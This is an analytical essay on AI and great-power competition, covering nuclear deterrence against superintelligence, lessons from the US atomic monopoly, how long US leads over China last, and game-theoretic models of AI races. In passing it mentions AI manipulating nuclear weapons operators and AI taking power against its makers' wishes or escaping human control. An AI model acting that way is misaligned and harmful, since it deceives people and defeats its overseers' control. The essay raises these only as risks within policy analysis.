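Nuclear-armed states spread their weapons among silos, trucks, aircraft and submarines so that some will survive any first strike. To avoid retaliation, an attacker with better AI would have to destroy nearly all of them, block the order to fire, or shoot down the weapons that were launched. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make this possible. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Amodei is less sure. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he says he is "not totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would hold against a "country of geniuses", his term for powerful AI, and that the stakes are too high to rely on it.

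Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so navies mainly listen for them. A submarine also disturbs the water's temperature, leaves a wake and slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. These signals are very faint, but AI is good at picking such patterns out of noise and combining readings from many sensors. It might also help invent better sensors. Pruet and colleagues note that superconductors make very sensitive magnetic sensors, and that AI has begun to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would be easier to use at sea. They knew of no confirmed breakthrough as of February 2026.

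In another scenario, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the science would have advanced by a century, reaching a level otherwise expected about 50 years after the newest American missile submarines are due to retire. The Pentagon has no experience of planning for such a change, and the American fleet would be in as much danger as any other country's.

AI would also help submarines hide. The Modern War Institute expects it to improve camouflage and deception as much as detection. Underwater drones could imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine, forcing an attacker to follow dozens of false targets. AI could also insert fake images into a satellite feed or corrupt the data used by an enemy's detection system. Russian and Ukrainian forces already use decoys that look like real weapons to cameras, radar and heat sensors. On this view, methods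 of hiding and detection will continue to overtake each other, as they have since the start of the nuclear age, but at a faster pace.

The attacker also needs to find all of the other side's nuclear forces at once. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the attacker's chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Any submarine that survives might carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. The attacker's odds would improve if one breakthrough exposed every submarine in the same way, and would get much worse if a few crews changed their habits at the right moment.

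Disabling the command system looks easier, since an attacker would only have to block the launch order, not destroy the weapons. Amodei raises the possibility of a cyberattack on the satellites that detect launches, or of AI that manipulates the people who operate nuclear weapons. But nuclear states have spent decades planning for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for that case. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. An attack on the command system could therefore set off the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

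On missile defence, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, in which Israel and its allies reportedly shot down 99% of some 300 drones and missiles. At the same rate, an average of three out of 300 nuclear warheads would get through, and the chance of stopping all of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a 95% chance of stopping them all, the defence would need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.98%. Firing several interceptors at each warhead could achieve that if the interceptors failed for unrelated reasons, but a good decoy might fool all of them. A rival could also use a weapon other than a missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that a missile shield would not stop.

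Amodei has another argument that doesn't depend on a perfect strike. He points out that a country might hesitate to use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones, even if the swarm could conquer it. An attacker could also gain control gradually, through AI surveillance and propaganda, so that there was never an obvious moment for a nuclear response. This seems more achievable than finding every submarine. But a government that saw its country falling under foreign control would have less and less to lose by making nuclear threats, and the attacker could not know what would trigger a nuclear response.

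A disarming strike would depend on inventions that nobody has made, while the means of hiding weapons and deceiving an attacker already exist. This offers only limited reassurance, because a superintelligence might invent things that people can't foresee. Amodei says that nuclear-armed democracies should make their deterrents more secure but can't be sure which defences would work. An attacker would also face uncertainty, since no one can rehearse a full disarming strike. Even with a 90% chance of success, a leader would have a one in ten chance of losing cities.

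False beliefs about such a strike could also be dangerous. A rival that suspected its weapons were vulnerable might put them on higher alert or attack first. Mitre warns that perceptions of AGI could matter as much as the technology. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises about the sudden arrival of AGI, participants who thought it gave the first mover an advantage favoured a more aggressive American response. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) similarly argues that the account of national security in *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

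### What the United States gained from its atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Those years are the closest we have to a historical test of the last step, in which a country turns a weapon only it has into power over its rivals.

The United States won few open concessions from its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would strengthen his position. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb, and the conference broke up without agreement. By 1948 communists backed by Moscow controlled most of Eastern Europe, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly also did not stop Stalin from building his own bomb. He had put the Soviet programme on an emergency footing two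 weeks after Hiroshima.

The gains from the American nuclear monopoly are harder to identify. During the Berlin blockade, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes supplying the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb also made it easier for the United States to promise to defend Western Europe after sending most of its wartime army home.

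The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that the United States had 13 bombs in the middle of 1947 and 50 a year later, none of them assembled. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in the meantime.

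So the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage, as Amadori and colleagues define it, even when it was the only country with the bomb. The claim that AI will matter as much as nuclear weapons did is therefore much weaker than premise 2.

In one respect, coercion could be harder with AI than it was with the bomb. After Hiroshima, every government knew what the bomb could do. A state with a secret cyber tool has to demonstrate it to give a rival much reason to give way, but the demonstration shows the rival what to repair. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell who has superintelligence, because nothing like the radioactive dust from a nuclear test would reveal that a computer in a data centre had passed some threshold. Aircraft with paper filters collected such dust from the Soviet test in 1949, and even then, according to the Modern War Institute, some senior American officials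 refused to believe that the US monopoly was over.

Historians still disagree about how much the American nuclear monopoly achieved, partly because its main effect may have been to prevent a war, and nobody can know whether Stalin would have started one without it. David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, since he did not want to look frightened. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) puts more weight on American illusions about how useful the bomb would be and how long the monopoly would last. Stalin's own statements do not settle the question, because he said in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves but was spending heavily to get one at the time.

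It is also unclear why Truman never threatened to destroy the Soviet Union unless it gave up its bomb programme, as a few people in the West urged at the time. He may have held back because he had too few bombs to be sure of winning, or because he and the American public would not accept killing millions of people in peacetime. These reasons would be weaker for a country whose AI could disarm a rival quickly and with little bloodshed, but they would still apply if its AI gave it only a better army or temporary access to the rival's computers.

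## How long a lead in AI lasts and whether being first decides the outcome

The Soviet Union ended the American atomic monopoly in four years, and its first bomb used about as much plutonium as the American bomb it copied. Catching up in AI is easier in one respect, because the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year as developers find better methods. A lead in chips therefore loses value even if the follower buys no more chips. Premise 3 still requires the lead to last long enough for the leader to use it.

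### A simple estimate of the time to catch up

Suppose that the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls g-fold a year, and that the follower's compute grows k-fold a year. If the follower has one unit of compute today, it will have kᵗ units after t years. Training the leader's present model takes R units today and R ÷ gᵗ units after t years. The follower catches up when kᵗ = R ÷ gᵗ, which gives

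t = ln R ÷ ln(gk)

If the gap is tenfold (R = 10) and the follower's compute does not grow (k = 1), the follower needs about 2.1 years when g is 3 and about 0.9 years when g is 13.

The two values of g come from measurements of different things. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the training compute needed to reach a given error in predicting text fell about threefold a year. The figure of 13 comes from Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, which tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

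That is the cost of running a finished model, not the compute needed to train one. A developer can make answers cheaper by training a small model for longer, which uses more training compute, or by accepting a smaller profit. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies charge a premium until competitors arrive. They also found that AI gets cheaper six times as fast as computing does, which implies that hardware accounts for a fall of only about 1.5-fold a year (13^(1/6) ≈ 1.5). *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in the price of a given score, of 5- to 10-fold a year.

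For training, threefold is the better-supported figure, but it is probably too low for a follower, because it covers only the first stage of training and a follower can learn from existing models. Rough calculations for models released since 2023 give a yearly fall of 16-fold or more for a follower, though the results vary greatly with the method. So 3 to 13 is a reasonable range for g, even though the 13 measures something else.

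The best estimate is that the United States has about seven times as much total compute as China. China's growth rate is uncertain, but the world's AI capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

| Leader's compute ÷ follower's (R) | Follower's yearly growth (k) | Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 25 months |
| 10 | 1 | 13 | 11 months |
| 7 | 3.3 | 3 | 10 months |
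| 7 | 3.3 | 13 | 6 months |
| 14 | 3.3 | 3 | 14 months |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 21 months |

The length of the lead depends on the logarithm of R, so widening the gap in chips once adds little time. Halving China's compute would raise R from 7 to 14 and, with g at 3, add less than four months to the lead. Stopping the growth of China's compute would add 11 months. Export controls therefore gain more time by slowing a rival's purchases year after year than by a single cut.

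The ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's can also change. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's grows 3.3-fold, the lead lengthens by only about a month each year.

The formula treats each country's compute as if it all went into one model, and it leaves out talent, data and theft. Its most serious omission is AI that speeds up its own development. Suppose the leader's AI doubles the pace at which its researchers find better methods, so that its training becomes ninefold more efficient each year instead of threefold, and the leader keeps these methods secret. If the follower still improves threefold and both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the time to catch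 up rises from 10 months to 16 after one year and 22 after two. If AI made the leader's research ten times faster, the lead would grow by more than four years every year. Secrecy matters as much as speed because any method that leaks also helps the follower.

### The gap between American and Chinese models in 2026

Epoch AI's count since 2023 gives an average gap of seven months, which is within the formula's range, but most of the gaps measured in 2026 were shorter. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A Mozilla report also put China's open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Raschka's figure for early December was 93 days.

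Converting a gap in scores into months takes some judgement. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index, but the best score rises by 14 points a year, so 8 points would normally take almost seven months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, explains how such differences arise. Developers release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Comparing it with the American model just above it makes the lag too short, and comparing it with the one just below makes the lag too long. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and compare the lines.

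Press reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% by October. Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what a point on the test is worth. Ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, are easier to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic at 1,503 and Alibaba at 1,449 in March. A 54-point difference means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time.

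The gap was much wider in cyberattacks, the field with the clearest military use so far. In July 2026 the American and British governments tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Moonshot had claimed the model was comparable to the best American ones. He thinks it was probably the most capable Chinese model at the time. A country can therefore be close behind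 in general ability but far behind in a skill that its rivals' armed forces care about.

The American lead is probably somewhat longer than these public comparisons show, since Anthropic and OpenAI also have unreleased models. But a public gap of three or four months is shorter than any figure in the table, which suggests that Chinese developers have had help that the formula doesn't account for.

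### Distillation, espionage and published research

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a follower copy the results of expensive research without repeating it. If the outputs include the stronger model's reasoning as well as its answers, the follower can copy the intermediate steps too. The follower needs a fairly capable model to start with, and distillation alone is more likely to bring it close to the leader than to take it past. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use. A company could protect its lead by keeping its best model private, but it would lose the revenue from selling access.

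On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as a standard technique. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems safer, because Chinese developers have also published new methods of their own. It is unclear how many months distillation saves them.

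Spies shortened the American nuclear lead in the 1940s. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway writes that without such help the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. Soviet engineers still had to obtain uranium and build reactors, which took much of the four years before their first test in 1949. By contrast, a thief who copies an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

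According to Hatz's review, the philosopher Toby Ord uses this history to argue against a plan in which developers would put off most safety work until just before they could build very powerful AI. Ord expects key ideas to leak about as fast as they did from the bomb programmes, so rival teams would be close behind and the leader would have hardly any time to make its AI safe. One project's leaks are not enough to establish a general rate, but AI companies have had similar trouble on a smaller scale. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) mentions a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its AI development.

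A follower can get much of what it needs openly. Abiri cites figures showing that developers released about 66% of the large general-purpose models of 2023 as open source, up from 44% a year earlier. Researchers also change jobs often, and trade secret law does not cover the general skill and experience they take with them. Sometimes a follower only needs to know that a method works. OpenAI showed its first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained them. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and published a paper describing its own method.

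### *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks that short leads undermine the usual argument for cutting safety rules, which is that a country should put off regulating AI until it has won the race. He calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions he thinks it depends on: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more to a country's security than rushing takes away.

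Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last. On the Arena leaderboard, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's compute and, in 2024, attracted $109 billion in private AI investment compared with China's $9.3 billion. He attributes the narrowing largely to efficiency. DeepSeek reportedly trained its January 2025 model for $6 million, while American competitors spent about $100 million, although he accepts that the full cost of developing DeepSeek's model was probably much higher.

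These figures make the convergence look more complete than it was. Arena ratings have no natural zero, so a lead expressed as a percentage of the rating means little. Stanford HAI also reports that the gap between open-weight and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly disappearing the year before. According to Epoch AI, every model at the front of its index since 2023 had come from the United States, so American developers have kept a short lead for years. But a country that stays seven months ahead has each new ability to itself for only seven months, which supports Abiri's conclusion better than his percentages do.

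Abiri's case that regulation does not slow developers is weaker. Under a British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision, firms won approval 40% faster, and those that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the scheme may have attracted better firms. He also notes that the median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress began charging drug companies fees to fund the regulator, along with other reforms. That is good evidence that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but not that companies develop drugs faster with a review than without one.

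Abiri also cites Chinese regulators' decision to hold back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. He is right that the case shows China regulates its developers too, but it also weakens his argument, because six months is about as long as the whole American lead. A rule that delayed only American developers by that much could end their lead. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can do such harm, but argues that how a rule is designed matters far more than whether there is one.

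His security argument uses three periods that Amodei described to the Senate in 2023. He expects unregulated AI to make disinformation and cyberattacks cheaper over the next year or so. In one to three years, it could help small groups make biological weapons, and after that, hurried developers might release AI that nobody can control. Rivals would have the same abilities within months, so if countries rushed, all of them would be less safe, which is why his title includes "mutually assured."

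This is a good argument against abandoning safety rules, but it does not settle how much compute a country should build. A government could prioritise data centres and still regulate what developers do with them. Abiri also concedes that sacrificing safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. A lead of a few months can be useful for work such as repairing software before a rival's AI finds the same flaws, and a developer can do that without dropping any safety rules.

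### Whether spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies three industrial revolutions and argues that the countries that gained most were those that spread general-purpose technologies throughout their economies, even when others led in invention. He therefore thinks that "who will be first?" is the wrong question.

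Britain rose in the first industrial revolution with a large supply of mechanics who could build, install and repair machines, though France's scientists were at least as good as Britain's. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. American firms had spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries, and American colleges trained ordinary engineers in large numbers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because the United States put computers to work in more industries and trained more people to program them.

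Reorganizing work around a new technology is slow. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not get most of their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920. Owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for one big motor, and much more from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the building around the work. Weapons can follow the same pattern. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but in 1940 Germany used tanks far better than Britain or France did.

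If AI spreads at a similar pace, a lead of a few months at the frontier will matter very little. A government would then do better to train people and help firms and armed forces use existing models. However, three revolutions are a small sample, and other factors, such as a huge home market, also helped the United States grow. Ding's cases also concern economic power over decades, so they are a poor guide to a cyberweapon that could take effect in a day.

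Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar conclusion about AI itself. They expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They do not treat such obstacles as permanent, and would look for ways to make the trials faster and more efficient. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that these bottlenecks exist in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The same reasoning applies to an army, whose officers have to retrain their units and decide when to trust a new model.

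Believers in self-improving AI reply that electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, whereas an AI able to do any office job could write the software, run the tests and train the staff that adoption requires. A company could start a million copies as soon as it had the chips. If the same AI also sped up research, the leader would pull further ahead while adoption became quicker, and the historical pattern would no longer hold. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that superintelligence will overcome all such obstacles "technological determinism". They point out that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share this belief and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down.

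Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI self-improvement seriously and are testing for it. They see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended ones. In their first tests, leading AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Epoch AI also concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research. Results like these go out of date quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve.

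Ding's historical cases cannot rule out the exception either, because people did all the adopting in them. But even a very capable AI would have to wait for some things, such as the construction of a new chip factory or a season of sea trials. Before relying on a new system in a war, commanders may also want to watch it work for longer than the lead lasts.

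## Whether the United States and China are in an arms race

The value of a short lead depends partly on what the follower is trying to do. Premise 4 is that a rival is also racing and that no agreement can bind it. Americans who talk about a race nearly always mean one against China, but they use the word in several senses.

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to one another. Such a race can start from a security dilemma, when one state arms for its own protection and its neighbour, unsure of its motives, does the same. A technology race is a contest to be first to develop or use something, as when drug companies compete for a patent, and it need not involve weapons. American and Chinese companies are clearly in a technology race, but that alone doesn't show that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, or that either country is building AI weapons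 because the other is.

The Pentagon has adopted the term "arms race". Announcing its AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth said that America's adversaries were already running a "wartime arms race", according to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*. In the strategy memorandum, sent to senior commanders on 9 January, he writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He also writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that an AI system might do things its users did not intend.

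Hegseth's memorandum uses the phrase "AI arms race" in a paragraph about buying systems whose parts are easy to replace. It doesn't mention China, AGI or superintelligence, and its public text gives no evidence of what rivals are doing, though it has a classified annex. Hegseth is describing a race to put existing AI to military use, not a race to invent superintelligence.

### When racing pays

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between racing and holding back. Holding back means developing AI slowly enough to test it properly, not giving it up. In this table, the first number in each pair is A's score and the second is B's.

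| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to state the case for racing before criticising it. They describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which A scores more by racing whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B holds back, 2 instead of 0 if B races), and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

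The table leaves out accidents. Let a rushed system have a chance p of causing a disaster that scores −6 for both states, and assume that careful development causes none. If both states race, there are two rushed systems, and the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − (1 − p)². When B holds back, A's expected score from racing is

4(1 − p) − 6p

When B holds back, A's score for racing falls below 3, its score for holding back, once p is more than 10%. When B races, A scores −6p by holding back and 2(1 − p)² − 6[1 − (1 − p)²] by racing, so holding back is better once p is more than 25%. The next table gives A's scores.

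| Chance that a rushed system causes disaster | Both hold back | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race, whatever B does |
| 5% | 3 | 3.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 | Race, whatever B does |
| 15% | 3 | 2.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 | Do the same as B |
| 30% | 3 | 1.0 | −1.8 | −2.1 | Hold back, whatever B does |

When the risk is below 10%, the states are still in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 10% and 25%, they have a coordination problem, in which each would hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. At a risk of 15%, A does better by holding back as long as it thinks the chance that B will race is below about 42%, so A's choice depends heavily on evidence about B's intentions. Above 25%, each state does better by holding back even if its rival races.

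These thresholds depend on how bad the disaster is. If it might kill everyone and scores −96, they fall to 1% and about 2%. They also depend on whether a second racer adds to the danger. If the total risk stays at p however many states race, perhaps because the first finished system determines the outcome, racing is always the better response to a rival that races. So people who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether to race.

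Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret, argued in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 article for Time, that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She thinks the right choice depends on several factors, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how much the danger grows when another party speeds up, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person sprints because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than someone else would.

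Grace had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers the year before. Nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would have "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction. Their answers were about such AI in general, not a rushed version, and nobody has a reliable way to measure p. But with a disaster that severe, even a much lower estimate would exceed both thresholds.

### Leaders, followers and safety work

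In these tables the two states are equals that each choose once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which one state can start ahead and both can wait. Each state's knowledge of a technology rises at random through three levels. In every period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has reached the second level, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

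The winner scores 0, the loser scores −e, and both states score −1 if there is a disaster. The number e lies between 0 and 1 and measures enmity, or how much each state minds the other winning. Since e is less than 1, both would rather lose the race than have the disaster, but some take the risk anyway.

In the model, safety work can raise the total risk. When e is 0.3, for example, neither state uses the most powerful version before mastering it if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but both use it at every stage if the chance is below about 17%. Researchers who reduced the chance from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore make each use safer but the race as a whole more dangerous. A larger improvement would bring the total risk down again. Safety work is less likely to backfire when enmity is high, because the states would have used the dangerous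 version anyway. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share a small safety advance with other countries until they have a bigger one.

Close contests are dangerous only in some conditions. If enmity is moderate or the follower has poor technology, the follower has little to gain from a gamble and waits, so the risk rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles while it is behind, and the risk falls when it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those neck and neck can hope to win fairly, but a runner a little way back can win only by cutting a corner.

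China's models are a few months behind America's and it has about a seventh of the compute, so it looks most like the competitor slightly behind the leader. If so, export controls that keep it slightly behind could make it more reckless, while controls that put it out of contention could make it less so. Stafford and colleagues warn against basing policy on this result. They prefer reducing enmity between the rivals, because greater enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

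*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, supports the idea of the reckless follower. People who were losing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often. They also based their choices on what their opponent had done before. However, players in an experiment risk far less than a government does.

Beliefs about what the winner will gain can also affect how dangerous a race is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. An official who tells the public that the first country to build superintelligence will win everything is describing that kind of race, and may help cause it.

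### The case against racing, and the best reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a state is racing to AGI if its main aim in AI policy is to get there first. They grant most of what supporters of a race believe, including that AGI is feasible soon and would bring a decisive strategic advantage. They then list five ways in which hurried development could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI might take power against its makers' wishes, or someone might use it to seize power. A rival might start a preventive war. A series of smaller disruptions might add up to a collapse, or people might gradually hand over control to AI because competition rewards it. Technical work on making AI obey its designers would directly prevent only the first of these.

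Supporters of racing often argue that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study, so a slower pace would delay their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. A test that shows that a model is dangerous is also of little use if the developer would lose too much by stopping.

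For these reasons Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a race between two states from 2 to 1. They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, so they lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. They point out that racing no longer beats holding back in every case, but on these numbers it is never worse. If its rival holds back, a state scores 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. They say that only the order of the scores matters, and that extinction may be much worse than their numbers imply. Most of their case therefore depends on a claim the table leaves out, that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

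The 15% row of the second table shows how much difference this can make. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B will race. If A can't influence B, racing is better, with an expected score of 0.3 against −0.1 for holding back. But if holding back would cut the chance that B races to 40%, its expected score would rise to 1.4. This would require B to see that A was holding back and have time to respond.

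In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply the argument to the United States and China. They see three risks in a race: the United States might lose it, it might lead to war, or people might lose control of AI. They are cautious about predicting war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close, and neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power over data centres. But either might risk an attack if the other's AI were visibly improving itself, and much of the hardware comes from Taiwan, over which the two could already go to war.

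Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's claim that a race can serve safety. He argued that a country well ahead can use part of its lead to make its AI safe, which a country with a close rival can't do. This makes sense if the leader does use its lead that way, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment supports them, and in his memorandum he claims an American lead and asks for more speed.

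The best reply to both papers is that a state that holds back alone may lose. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people worried about safety argue that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. In the tables, holding back while the rival races gives the lowest score until the risk reaches 25%. An old theory also underlies the wish to stay ahead. Abiri notes that the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that a clear superiority of power keeps the peace, because the stronger side need not fight and the weaker side would be foolish to.

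Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, and they think no government is ever certain of this. They are probably right, but a high enough probability is sufficient reason to race if the government has little hope of changing it. The reply is therefore strong if China is set on reaching superintelligence first, but much weaker if it isn't, or if "holding back" means a few more months of testing by a country that is already ahead. Even if China weren't competing, American companies would still race one another.

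### What China is pursuing

The fullest official statement of China's aims is its 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) reports that AI appears in the plan 52 times, five times as often as in the previous one, and that computing power has its own chapter. The government wants AI in use across 90% of the economy by 2030. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the government also promises "extraordinary measures" in the plan to make China a leader in AI and other advanced technologies. Many researchers noticed new confidence in the plan, since five years earlier Chinese officials had mainly worried about falling too far behind.

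The plan says much less about AGI. The draft called on the country to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), from the consultancy Trivium China, calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes the reference as careful and brief, and takes it as a sign that Beijing is still more interested in near-term uses. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that the plan prioritizes wide adoption and treats AI as a general-purpose technology. A commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), calls the government's tone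 "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese developers are doing.

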